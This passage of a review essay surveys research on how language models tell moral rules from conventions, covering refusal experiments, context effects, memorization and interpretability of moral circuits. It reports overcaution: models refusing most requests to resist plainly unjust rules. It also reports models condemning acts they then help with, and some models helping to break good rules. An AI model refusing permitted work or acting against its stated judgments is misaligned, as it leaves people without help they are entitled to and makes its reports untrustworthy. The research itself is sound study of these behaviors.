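Pattison and colleagues combined the families with 19 types of authority, including national governments, military commanders, schools, landlords, families and clubs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases as informal messages from a user who wants to do the forbidden thing rather than file a complaint. Automated checks removed cases where the user's method, such as forgery, gave a model another reason to refuse, and cases where a moderate, impartial person could still defend the rule. Two people then reviewed 200 of the finished cases and passed 98%.

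The researchers sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Another copy of GPT-5.4 sorted the responses without being told which model had written each one. It counted a response as help only if the user could act on it, so the refusals include messages that offer sympathy and legal advice but don't help the user get around the rule. Two human reviewers agreed closely with this sorting.

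Models refused 75.4% of requests to break indefensible rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of control requests, so the quality of a rule had some effect on whether they helped, though not much. They helped most often when the rule came from an illegitimate authority (32.9%) and least often when the user had a good reason for an exception (22.7%).

Models refuse partly to avoid giving out dangerous information. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the cases with indefensible rules because a useful answer would require knowledge, such as of computer security, that could do damage elsewhere. In the remaining cases, models still refused 59.6% of the time, but they distinguished good rules from bad ones much better. They helped 33.3 percentage points more often with bad rules than with control rules, compared with 9.2 points in the flagged cases. The models evidently have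 some ability to judge rules, but the risk of misuse makes them less likely to act on it.

The models also varied widely. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests against bad rules, and letting the main model reason before answering did not raise its rate. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of the control requests, which involved breaking good rules. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive and not more discriminating. That is a little harsh, since the gap between its two rates is 24.5 points, compared with an average of about 20, but it still helps people break good rules too often to be a good example. The researchers found that Gemini and Claude performed best, though no model both helped often against bad rules and firmly refused to help break good ones.

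In 57.5% of the cases with indefensible rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognize that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. Their figures support a weaker claim, because a response counted as discussing the question even if the model decided that the rule was fine, and the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with such discussion too readily. The 57.5% must therefore include an unknown share of responses that defended the rule or barely considered the question.

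GPT-5.4 flagged a separate harm, such as legal exposure or physical danger, as a reason in about 70% of the responses that gave no help. The researchers think this figure is too high, which would mean that more of the refusals were blind than the flags suggest. They also note that they kept only obvious injustices, so the results don't cover rules that reasonable people disagree about.

Another problem with the justified exceptions is that the definitions used to write the cases include a driver who speeds through a school zone because she is late for work and a company that hides serious risks in dense footnotes. A model should refuse to help with either. The automated checks should have removed cases like these, but if some got through, part of the low rate of help in this family reflects good judgment.

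The experiment doesn't separate moral rules from conventions, so these refusals don't prove that models mistake conventions for moral rules. A model might refuse to help an employee evade the ban on red clothing, a clear example of a silly rule, because it thinks staff should follow workplace rules while they are in force. According to social domain theory, people treat conventions this way, and such a model would have no objection to red clothes once the employer dropped the ban.

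In a more revealing example from the same family, the law requires a government clerk to deny marriage licenses to same-sex couples, and the clerk wants to issue them anyway. Here, obeying the rule hurts people. A model that refuses to help the clerk gives the existence of the rule more weight than the harm the rule does, which is convention-bound generalization. Pattison and colleagues report rates of help for whole families and types of authority, so their averages combine the clerk example with the one about red clothes.

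### Orders, and what moves people to disobey them

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied what leads models to choose to break a rule. They gave 22 models short dilemmas with two options, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They then added context to the same dilemma. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly described someone's suffering, and a third replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. For example, people who would never smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child.

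In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models tended to keep the rule. The added context moved nearly all the models toward breaking it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas also moved toward breaking the rule. Context about relationships affected people most, at about 12 points, and an explicit statement of the consequences affected them least, at about 8. Stating the consequences had the largest effect on most models.

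Sauter and Schirmer noticed an exception in dilemmas that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these dilemmas, all three kinds of context moved people strongly toward disobeying the order but barely changed the models' answers. The researchers suspect that companies' training makes models prioritize instructions, even those given to characters in a story.

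Every version of these dilemmas contained the order, so the comparison shows how far other considerations can persuade people and models to disobey a command, not how the command itself changes their verdicts. The finding also comes from reading a small set of dilemmas and has no figures of its own, and military scenes may make models cautious for other reasons. The models were far from rigid elsewhere. When a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform explicitly stated the harm that a ban would prevent, people's answers shifted moderately, while some models reversed theirs completely.

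If models do give so much weight to orders, they could fail the authority question in two ways. A model may refuse to save somebody because an officer has forbidden it, or accept an assault because an officer has allowed it. The stand-down order tests only the first failure. An experimenter could test both by keeping the scene the same and varying only whether the officer forbids the act, permits it, orders it or says nothing, much as Kelly and colleagues did with the sergeant who beats his trainees.

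### Interview questions that models have not faced

No published study appears to have asked current models the full set of criterion questions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) cites Turiel's criteria, but its experiments concern the models' internal workings. The studies of verdicts and conduct cover some of the interview but omit the parts that matter most for telling moral rules from conventions.

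| Question in the interview | Nearest evidence from models | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act wrong, and how wrong? | Ratings in Kirgis | Breaches of conventions that a group actually keeps |
| Would it be all right if there were no rule? | None of these studies | Whether models drop the verdict on pajamas and keep the one on pushing |
| Would it be all right if an authority allowed it? | Dilemmas with orders in Sauter and Schirmer | Permission to hurt somebody, compared with permission to break a convention |
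| Would it be wrong in another place or time? | None of these studies | Whether verdicts on harm travel further than verdicts on custom |
| Why is it wrong? | Explanations in Aharoni and colleagues and Kasat | Whether the stated reason matches the model's answers about rules and permission |

A tester would have to ask all of these questions about the same act. If the researchers in Ulan Bator had stopped at the authority question, they could have mistaken the students' firm verdicts on eating noodles by hand for judgments about a victim. A tester could make the same mistake with a model that habitually says no to every kind of permission.

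The interview also needs to test what models do, since their actions can differ from their stated judgments. GPT-5 condemned acts it then helped with, and many of the models in *Blind Refusal* discussed a rule's faults before siding with the rule. A model might say that pushing is wrong even if a principal allows it, and still write an announcement inviting pupils to push each other.

### Familiar examples and small changes of wording

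Models may have memorized the expected answers to many more examples than the swing and the pajamas, which puts many of the results on their verdicts in doubt. The scenes in the moral foundations survey date from 2015, and Haidt's story about the family that eats its dog dates from 1993.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows that models can seem better at moral judgment than they are when the scenarios are familiar. On 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, the models' ratings matched people's well. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that changed the meaning. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. People rated the second campaign much less moral, but the models rated the two about equally, apparently because the wording is so similar. A model that judges new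 cases by their resemblance to old sentences has not understood the reasons for the old judgments, even if it reproduces those judgments perfectly.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on familiar and new moral cases more systematically. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to analyze the cases, and recruited people to judge the analyses against those of laypeople. On 12 published cases, every model did as well as the laypeople or better, even though the researchers had selected the best human answers. On 12 unpublished cases, several models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered morally.

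Memorization may not be the main cause, however. Kilov and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the new cases and removed morally loaded words, so the models had to find the moral issue themselves. Either change could explain the drop. Users' messages are usually new and full of irrelevant details, so a model in everyday use faces both problems together.

Wording can matter even when the content stays the same. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of scenes from the same moral foundations survey and asked which act was worse, to test whether the choices fit any consistent ranking. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than irreverence, it should also judge cruelty worse than irreverence. Each model judged scenes at six levels of severity, which gave 30 sets of choices, and saw every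 pair in both orders.

Swapping the order of the two scenes changed the ranking of values, or the way the choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of the 30 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst kind of breach in one order and the second least bad in the other.

The instability disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all levels and both orders. Four of the five models then had consistent rankings that were very similar to each other and much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Kirgis showed the models one scene at a time, so the order within a pair could not affect the ratings, but those ratings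 are also averages over many scenes. An average can look like a stable set of values even if the model would not show those values in any single conversation.

People's moral choices also depend on the order in which they hear the options, though. Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's first word, before it could do any reasoning, and reasoning might make the answers steadier. But when Sauter and Schirmer turned on reasoning in GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model, context still shifted both models' answers about as much as it did without reasoning.

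The evidence on what models know about morality is more favorable. Earlier researchers had graded models' essays on certain dilemmas against philosophers' lists of what a good analysis should consider, with mediocre results. Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought this comparison unfair and, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked the models to write such lists themselves. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays had scored only about 70%.

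Memorization can't explain all of this, because much smaller models covered 81% to 86% of the points, and one of them, Mistral 7B, came out before the dilemmas were published. But listing moral considerations must be fairly easy if a small, old model can do it nearly as well as the best ones. The small models' essays scored only 53% to 58%, so they didn't always bring up considerations they knew when nobody had asked for a list. Zhu and Lazar also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases, so a model may know that a detail is irrelevant and still let it change the verdict.

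These problems affect the studies of conduct differently. Because Pattison and colleagues had new cases written, no model could have memorized the right responses. But each case had only one wording and one author model, and was always a request for help in getting around something. Some models may refuse because of that phrasing and would help if the user described the same plan more neutrally. Sauter and Schirmer guarded against such effects by asking every question in three forms, in both orders and ten times over. They averaged the answers, which makes the overall shifts more reliable but can hide the fact that a model's answers depend on the phrasing.

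Invented acts, like the nonsense words in Smetana's experiment, would keep a model from reciting a known verdict, but the phrasing of the question could still sway it. A tester would need to ask about each act in several wordings and check whether the model gives the same verdict each time. If a model says in one wording that pushing is wrong even with the principal's permission, and in another that the permission makes it acceptable, it has not based either answer on the reason for the rule.

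## How language models represent moral and other norms internally

Asking a model about the same act in several wordings shows how consistent its judgment is, but not how it reaches that judgment. It might use the same internal parts to judge a theft and a breach of table manners, or separate ones. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by altering one part of the model while it runs and checking how the answer changes.

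### Changing one part of a model at a time

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Units within each layer, called attention heads, bring in information from earlier words. For example, after "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", the model predicts the next word from the hidden state at "is", so attention heads must have carried information about "Mocking" there.

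To find the attention heads that affect a model's verdict, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a few words, such as "Mocking a crying child" and "Comforting a crying child", and save each head's output. Then they run the mocking prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the comforting prompt. If the model now gives more probability to words like "good", that head helps the model distinguish the two acts.

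Researchers can also remove a head's contribution, usually by replacing its output with the average of that output over many prompts. This tests whether the model needs the head. Removing a head may have little effect even if copying its output changes the answer, because other heads can carry the same information.

Neither method shows what the head responds to. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral issue, but it also calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A head that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini try to separate these three possibilities in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*.

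### One pair, step by step

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Five annotators rated 242 of them without knowing what kind each pair was. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended better version and at least four identified the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral or none).

| Standard | Better version | Change in the worse version | Pairs kept |
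|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" replaces "comforting" | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" replaces "inspecting" | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" replaces "greeting" | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" replaces "trimming" | 24 |
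| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" replaces "verifying" | 24 |
| None | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "Severe drought" replaces "steady rain" | 40 |

The annotators rated how moral the difference in each pair was on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the moral pairs an average of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2.

Each phrase followed two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day good and one calling a flat tire bad, and ended in either "is morally" or "is". The researchers scored the model's prediction for the next word as the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "good" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones.

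Suppose a model scores 0.4 for comforting the child and −0.3 for mocking the child, a gap of 0.7. (These numbers are made up, but the method is the real one.) Copying one head's output from the comforting run into the mocking run raises the mocking score to −0.26, so the head's effect is 0.04. The researchers repeat this for every head and add up the sizes of all the effects. Say the total is 2. It can exceed the gap, because each head is tested alone with all the others in place. This head's share is then 0.04/2, or 2%. For head *h* and pair *i*, with *e* as the effect,

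share(*i*, *h*) = |*e*(*i*, *h*)| / (sum of |*e*(*i*, *h*′)| over all heads *h*′)

Suppose ten heads together account for 10% of the total for the crying child. If they also account for 10% of the total for greeting or avoiding the host, the ratio of the two shares is 1, and the heads matter no more for the moral pair than for the etiquette pair. Heads that specialized in morality would have a ratio well above 1.

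Shares are necessary because raw effects are misleading. In an earlier search, Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with neutral pairs, such as one about the weather in Paris in summer and winter. In one small Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. When the comparison pairs were instead about other norms and also ended in "is morally", the average head's effect was about the same for both. A researcher who compares moral sentences only with neutral ones could easily label ordinary parts of a model "moral".

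### The same heads for manners and morals

The main test covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had appeared most closely tied to morality in the earlier search and tested them on the new pairs.

When the prompt included "morally", the ratio of the supposedly moral heads' share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms was 1.00, averaged over the models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs. Compared with only the etiquette pairs, which are the closest to conventional rules, the ratios were 0.95 with the word and 0.94 without it.

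These heads also mattered about as much for other norms as for morality. With "morally" in the prompt, removing all ten reduced the gap by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others, compared with about 1% for ten random heads. The researchers then tested 400 one-sentence scenarios, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms," from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral judgments. Removing the ten heads cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%.

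The heads seem to help with judgments of good and bad in general, not only those about norms. Winning a raffle is better than losing it, for example, but neither involves behaving well or badly. When the prompt left out "morally", the heads contributed the same share for pairs like this as for pairs about norms. They seem to help somewhat less when a phrase is about a thing rather than a person.

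Some of this may depend on asking for evaluative words. When the models instead chose between the two versions as option A or option B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other norms. The other models could apparently choose the better act without relying especially on the heads that help them call the worse one "wrong".

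Liga and colleagues found the same overlap between moral and non-moral norms in whole hidden states. Using the non-moral norms, they averaged the hidden states for the acceptable versions and subtracted the average for the unacceptable ones. This gave them a direction, a fixed pattern of change that researchers can add to a hidden state or remove from it. Adding it made all 14 models judge moral acts more favorably too.

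### The models can still tell the standards apart

The models could usually identify which kind of norm was involved. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences and then asked them to complete phrases such as "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of". Of the words for the five standards, each model gave the annotators' choice the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even the models with a billion parameters could do this.

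This knowledge has only a small effect on verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found the direction associated with words like "morality" and either removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. The gap on moral pairs shrank by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight, and the gap on other norms shrank by less or not at all. The gap of 0.7 in the crying child example would fall to between 0.62 and 0.69, and the model would still clearly prefer comforting to mocking.

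A simple classifier trained on the output of the ten heads identified the standard in 83% of cases. A classifier trained on ten random heads did equally well, although random heads have very little effect on the verdict. Information about the standard is spread throughout the model, so being able to read a category from one part is weak evidence about what that part does.

The classifiers might just be recognizing topics, since moral phrases more often mention things like theft or children. To check, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, one twin describes driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt, and the other describes driving off without fastening one's own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. The models also judged harm to others more severely than the same harm to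 oneself in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never did the reverse. This is encouraging, because a model must detect a victim before it can apply a rule for the victim's sake. But the twins compare morality with prudence, so a model could pass this test and still treat a dress code as a moral rule.

The researchers also examined sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few "features" from a large catalogue. Each feature is meant to stand for something people can recognize. Features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally". When phrases about things like the harvest ended in "is morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. When moral phrases ended in "is", the features were nearly inactive. Using such a feature to monitor a model for wrongdoing might mostly detect conversations about ethics.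 However, these autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed features that do respond to moral content.

### Moral foundations against social norms

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, emphasize what distinguishes moral content. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They expanded the moral foundations survey that Kirgis used to about 200 scenes for each of five foundations, leaving out liberty. They also wrote scenes about breaches of social norms for comparison, citing Turiel's distinction as the reason.

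For each moral foundation, such as care, Yu and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states over the scenes for that foundation and subtracted the average for the social-norm scenes. The resulting direction should point toward the foundation and away from convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

Separation can be measured by how often a randomly chosen post about a foundation, such as care, lies further along that foundation's direction than a randomly chosen comparison post. Guessing would give 50%. In the seven base models, which had not been fine-tuned, the figure was above 55% for every foundation, with medians from 56% for loyalty to 61% for authority. Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable", but these figures are modest, and they come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The paper describes the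 comparison posts sometimes as social-norm posts and sometimes as non-moral ones, so part of the separation may be between moral posts and posts that don't concern norms at all.

The foundations don't match the categories of social domain theory either. The original authority scenes include the girl who takes the car after her curfew, which Turiel might class as a conventional breach or a mixed one. Social domain theory groups fairness with harm, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training rewards compliance. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since most of the base models show the same pattern. The closeness could also just reflect how people on Reddit write about fairness and authority. If fairness and obedience really are close together in these models, developers who want a model to defend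 fairness against an authority have a particular reason to test that it does.

Fine-tuning changed these directions but did not create them. It made care stand out more in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and all five foundations stand out less in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training a model on new scenes of harm and convention therefore adjusts distinctions the model already makes, and could sharpen them in one model and blur them in another.

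Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' hidden states. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, this steadily shifted answers to the matching part of a moral questionnaire. They did not check whether judgments of social norms also shifted, so the effect may not be specific to morality. Liga and colleagues tried something similar with a direction that ran from other norms toward moral phrases. This made the models more likely to call a matter moral but also lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase, including those about manners.

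There is a related doubt about whether the autoencoder features in the study by Yu and colleagues represent moral judgments. GPT-5.1 described what each feature responded to, and human experts checked the descriptions. Some are plausible, such as separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. But one of the features labeled "authority" responds to mentions of assistants, as in "assistant professor". That topic is loosely connected with hierarchy, but detecting it is very different from judging that somebody ought to obey.

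### Rules against consequences

A person can also justify a verdict by citing a rule, as when a child says that noise is wrong "because there is a rule". Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a related difference inside three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question about an act either stated a rule and asked whether the act was acceptable under it, or asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. For each type, the right answer was "acceptable" for half of the training questions and "unacceptable" for the rest.

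This design let Shi look for two directions, one that distinguished rule questions from consequence questions and one that distinguished acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. A question's position along one direction was almost unrelated to its position along the other. Here too, the models seem to represent whether an act is acceptable separately from the kind of consideration involved.

However, the direction for rules and consequences may reflect little more than the wording of the questions. On test questions that used the training templates, a classifier using the hidden state was right every time, but so was one that only counted words. Shi also wrote 32 questions with new phrasings. The hidden-state classifier got 59% of them right, which is too close to chance to mean much with so few questions, while a simple list of keywords got 75%.

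Adding the direction changed the models' answers. In one test, Shi used scenes where the rule and the consequences supported opposite verdicts. Adding the direction raised a model's accuracy on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven, and left it at eight out of ten on the consequence questions. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect, so the models don't depend on it. The direction also didn't predict whether a model would reason from rules or from consequences when the question didn't suggest either.

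That last result matters most for anyone who wants a model to follow a rule for the reason behind it, because a model may detect that a question mentions people's welfare without basing its answer on their welfare. Much as in Kasat's study of high-minded justifications, it is easier to find the language of a reason in a model than to find evidence that the model relies on that reason.

### Shared parts do not mean confused categories

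All three studies found that models carry information about what kind of matter they are judging. Liga and colleagues and Shi both found that this information is largely separate from the verdict. The main difference is that Yu and colleagues describe distinct moral directions, whereas Liga and colleagues found general mechanisms. The choice of models can't explain this difference, because all three studies included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

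Differences in method explain most of the difference between these findings. Yu and colleagues looked for what distinguishes texts about care from other texts, while Liga and colleagues looked for what changes a model's verdict. A model can represent moral topics distinctly and still use the same attention heads to judge them all "good" or "bad". The studies also found stronger effects from adding a direction than from removing one. Adding enough of a direction can change an answer even if the model hardly uses that direction on its own.

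It is still unclear how much the category affects the verdict. The best estimate is a few per cent, but it comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters. It also measures how strongly a model prefers one act to another, not whether that preference would persist if a principal gave permission.

A model that uses the same heads for morality and convention doesn't necessarily confuse the two. The three imagined models that disagreed after the principal allowed pushing and pajamas could each use the same heads to express disapproval of both kinds of violation, and each have a ratio of 1.00, because they differ in how they respond to the permission.

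None of these studies varies whether an authority permits an act. Shi comes closest by stating a rule in half of the questions, but never lifts the rule while keeping the act the same. The models are also small compared with the leading commercial ones, whose internal numbers companies seldom release. Liga and colleagues gave even their chat models bare phrases to complete, so their results may not apply to conversations.

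A researcher could use the copying method to study permission, with prompts in which a school principal either forbids or allows pushing, and matching prompts about pajamas. Copying the heads' outputs from the "allows" prompt into the "forbids" prompt would show which heads pass information about permission to the model's verdict. In a model that has learned the reason behind the rule, this should change the answer about pajamas but not the one about pushing. The researcher could then remove the direction for moral matters and repeat the test. If the model now judged pushing acceptable whenever the principal allowed it, that would be good evidence that it had been using the moral category to decide when permission counts.

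## What language models learn about norms from interaction

A language model can work out a norm from interaction during a conversation, without any change to its weights. Developers can also train the model on records of many interactions, which changes its weights and so affects every later conversation. Synthetic interaction data is meant for training, but learning within a conversation is easier to study because a researcher can invent a norm, enforce it and see what the model does.

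### A debate with a hidden rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) introduced a language model to a group that enforces a rule without stating it. Three models debate hard multiple-choice questions. Two are established members who know the rule and always follow it, and the third is a newcomer. The rule might be that every message must contain a check mark, or that the invented word "drendal" replaces "and".

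All three models first answer the question separately, then exchange reasoning over three rounds, in which they can revise their answers. If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the other two share their reasoning with it. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), gets more questions right when it can see the others' reasoning, so it benefits from finding the rule. Over a series of 50 questions, it mostly watches the others at first and gradually has to take part more.

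Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules that models were unlikely to have learned in pretraining. They adapted 38 of the rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with a farewell, from a test of how well models follow instructions. The other ten use invented words. All 48 are silly rules, since breaking them hurts nobody.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly and rarely followed the rule, even when the much stronger Claude Sonnet played the newcomer. The researchers then tried adding four kinds of "normative module", a second model that studies the record and edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it.

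| Module | How it edits the draft |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes it resemble the established members' messages, without stating any rule |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then makes the draft fit the description |
| Contrastive | Looks for what separates the members' messages from newcomer messages that got no response |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule to be, and revises the estimates after each debate |

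The modules helped a lot. Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time on average. Results also depended on the model inside the module. Newcomers followed the rule 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but about 35% of the time with the smaller Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano.

Rules that required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase were followed most often, 61% of the time, while rules that required using a word an exact number of times were followed 17% of the time. Some of the differences are hard to explain by the rules themselves. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but a rule to begin with "zorbax" just 2%.

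Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that models need a component built for learning norms. But the newcomer's own instructions don't mention a rule and direct it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. A person who didn't know the group had a hidden rule might also keep politely trying to start a conversation. The modules' instructions direct the model to imitate the group's way of writing or to look for a hidden rule, and that hint alone may account for part of the improvement.

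### Copying habits along with the rule

Members of real groups also have habits that nobody enforces, and Wynn and colleagues imitated this by giving individual members habits of their own. The rule might require a lightning-bolt emoji, while one member also adds stars and another keeps using the invented word "velmish". The newcomer never loses a response for leaving out the stars or "velmish", so it only needs to adopt the lightning bolt.

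Newcomers copied the habits too, and those that followed the rule more often also copied the habits more often. Many copied a habit more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which account for how the group reacts, reduced the copying somewhat but didn't stop it.

The modules' written descriptions show that, besides editing carelessly, they got some of the rules wrong. In one case, the Theory of Mind module identified the lightning bolt but also listed the star, "velmish" and the word "side" as required. It made up uses for these extra items, such as stars to mark secondary points in lists. In another case, the rule required a star, but the Contrastive module's description mentioned only "velmish".

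Copying everything can be a sensible precaution when it takes little effort. Adding a star takes almost none, while a newcomer that breaks the rule loses the others' help. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left to answer the question.

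Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the models kept copying even though it put them at a disadvantage. This is plausible because the drop was largest where copying had been most common, but that evidence is indirect. The long habits could also have made the rule harder to spot, or the modules could have shortened the messages badly. Counting the newcomers' sonnets would test the researchers' inference more directly.

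Young children often copy unnecessary actions, a behavior psychologists call over-imitation. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it too, even though tapping does nothing. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children copy such actions because they see the actions as norms. But children are selective. In a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a drawback.

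Wynn and colleagues see no such selectivity in the models and conclude that current systems imitate behavior without working out which parts a group enforces. That conclusion is too broad. The newcomer had 4 billion parameters and the modules in the detailed results had at most 31 billion, while the leading models at the end of 2026 are far more capable. The children also had an easier task, because they didn't have to infer a rule from silence while writing to a word limit.

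### Why silly rules can be useful

Research on simulated groups suggests that it could be a mistake for developers to leave arbitrary rules out of the training data and teach only the rules that protect somebody, even if models have trouble telling enforced rules from habits.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) contrasts silly rules with important ones, such as speed limits, which directly benefit other people when followed. Its main example of silly rules comes from the Awá of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers saw little practical use in much of this, but the Awá mocked the one man who used bright feathers and made his arrows too long. An AI system that learned only the useful steps of arrow-making would break the group's rules.

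The researchers simulated groups of 100 agents to find out what silly rules might do for a group. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. A third party breaks the rule unless the bystander is the sort who punishes offenders. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point when the bystander is a punisher and loses one otherwise. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it from experience:

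estimated share of punishers = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Here *α* is the number of punishers the member has met and *β* the number of non-punishers, each added to a starting value that represents earlier experience. Suppose that 60% of the members are punishers. A confident member might start with *α* = 30 and *β* = 20, and a member whose confidence has been shaken might start with *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.8. Both start with an estimate of 0.6. After meeting one non-punisher, the confident member's estimate falls to 30/51, or 0.59, while the shaken member's falls to 1.2/3, or 0.4. This gives the shaken member a reason to leave, even though the group is worth staying in.

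Silly rules give members more chances to see who punishes. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member sees how ten bystanders respond for every important interaction, and risks little in nine of those ten interactions. About three-quarters of the shaken groups with this many silly rules survived to the end of the simulation, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, leaving was the better choice, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. These benefits depended on silly rules taking little effort to enforce. If members already had a good idea of how many others were punishers, silly rules only added a burden and made the group more likely to collapse.

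Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found another benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents used reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, as they moved around a small simulated world eating berries worth four points each. One kind of berry was poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after an agent ate one, the berries it ate were worth only one point each. This delay made it hard for the agents to learn which kind was poisonous.

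Agents could also zap each other, with the attacker losing 20 points and the target 35. In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. The other agents saw anyone who ate it change color, and zapping that agent earned a net 15 points. In other groups, a harmless berry was also taboo, with the same consequences.

Without any taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When eating it was taboo, they learned first to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry. With the additional silly taboo, they learned both faster, and for a time in the middle of training the group earned more points in total, even after subtracting the points lost to extra punishment. Köster and colleagues explain that punishing is the same skill whatever rule an offender has broken, so the silly rule provides extra practice, whereas agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. To check this,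 the researchers placed single agents in a room containing only one berry or one offender. Agents from groups with the silly taboo were quicker to punish the offender and better at avoiding the poison.

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some groups with only the important rule went back to zapping innocent agents, while groups with the silly rule did not. The silly rule also tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, although the benefit did not increase steadily.

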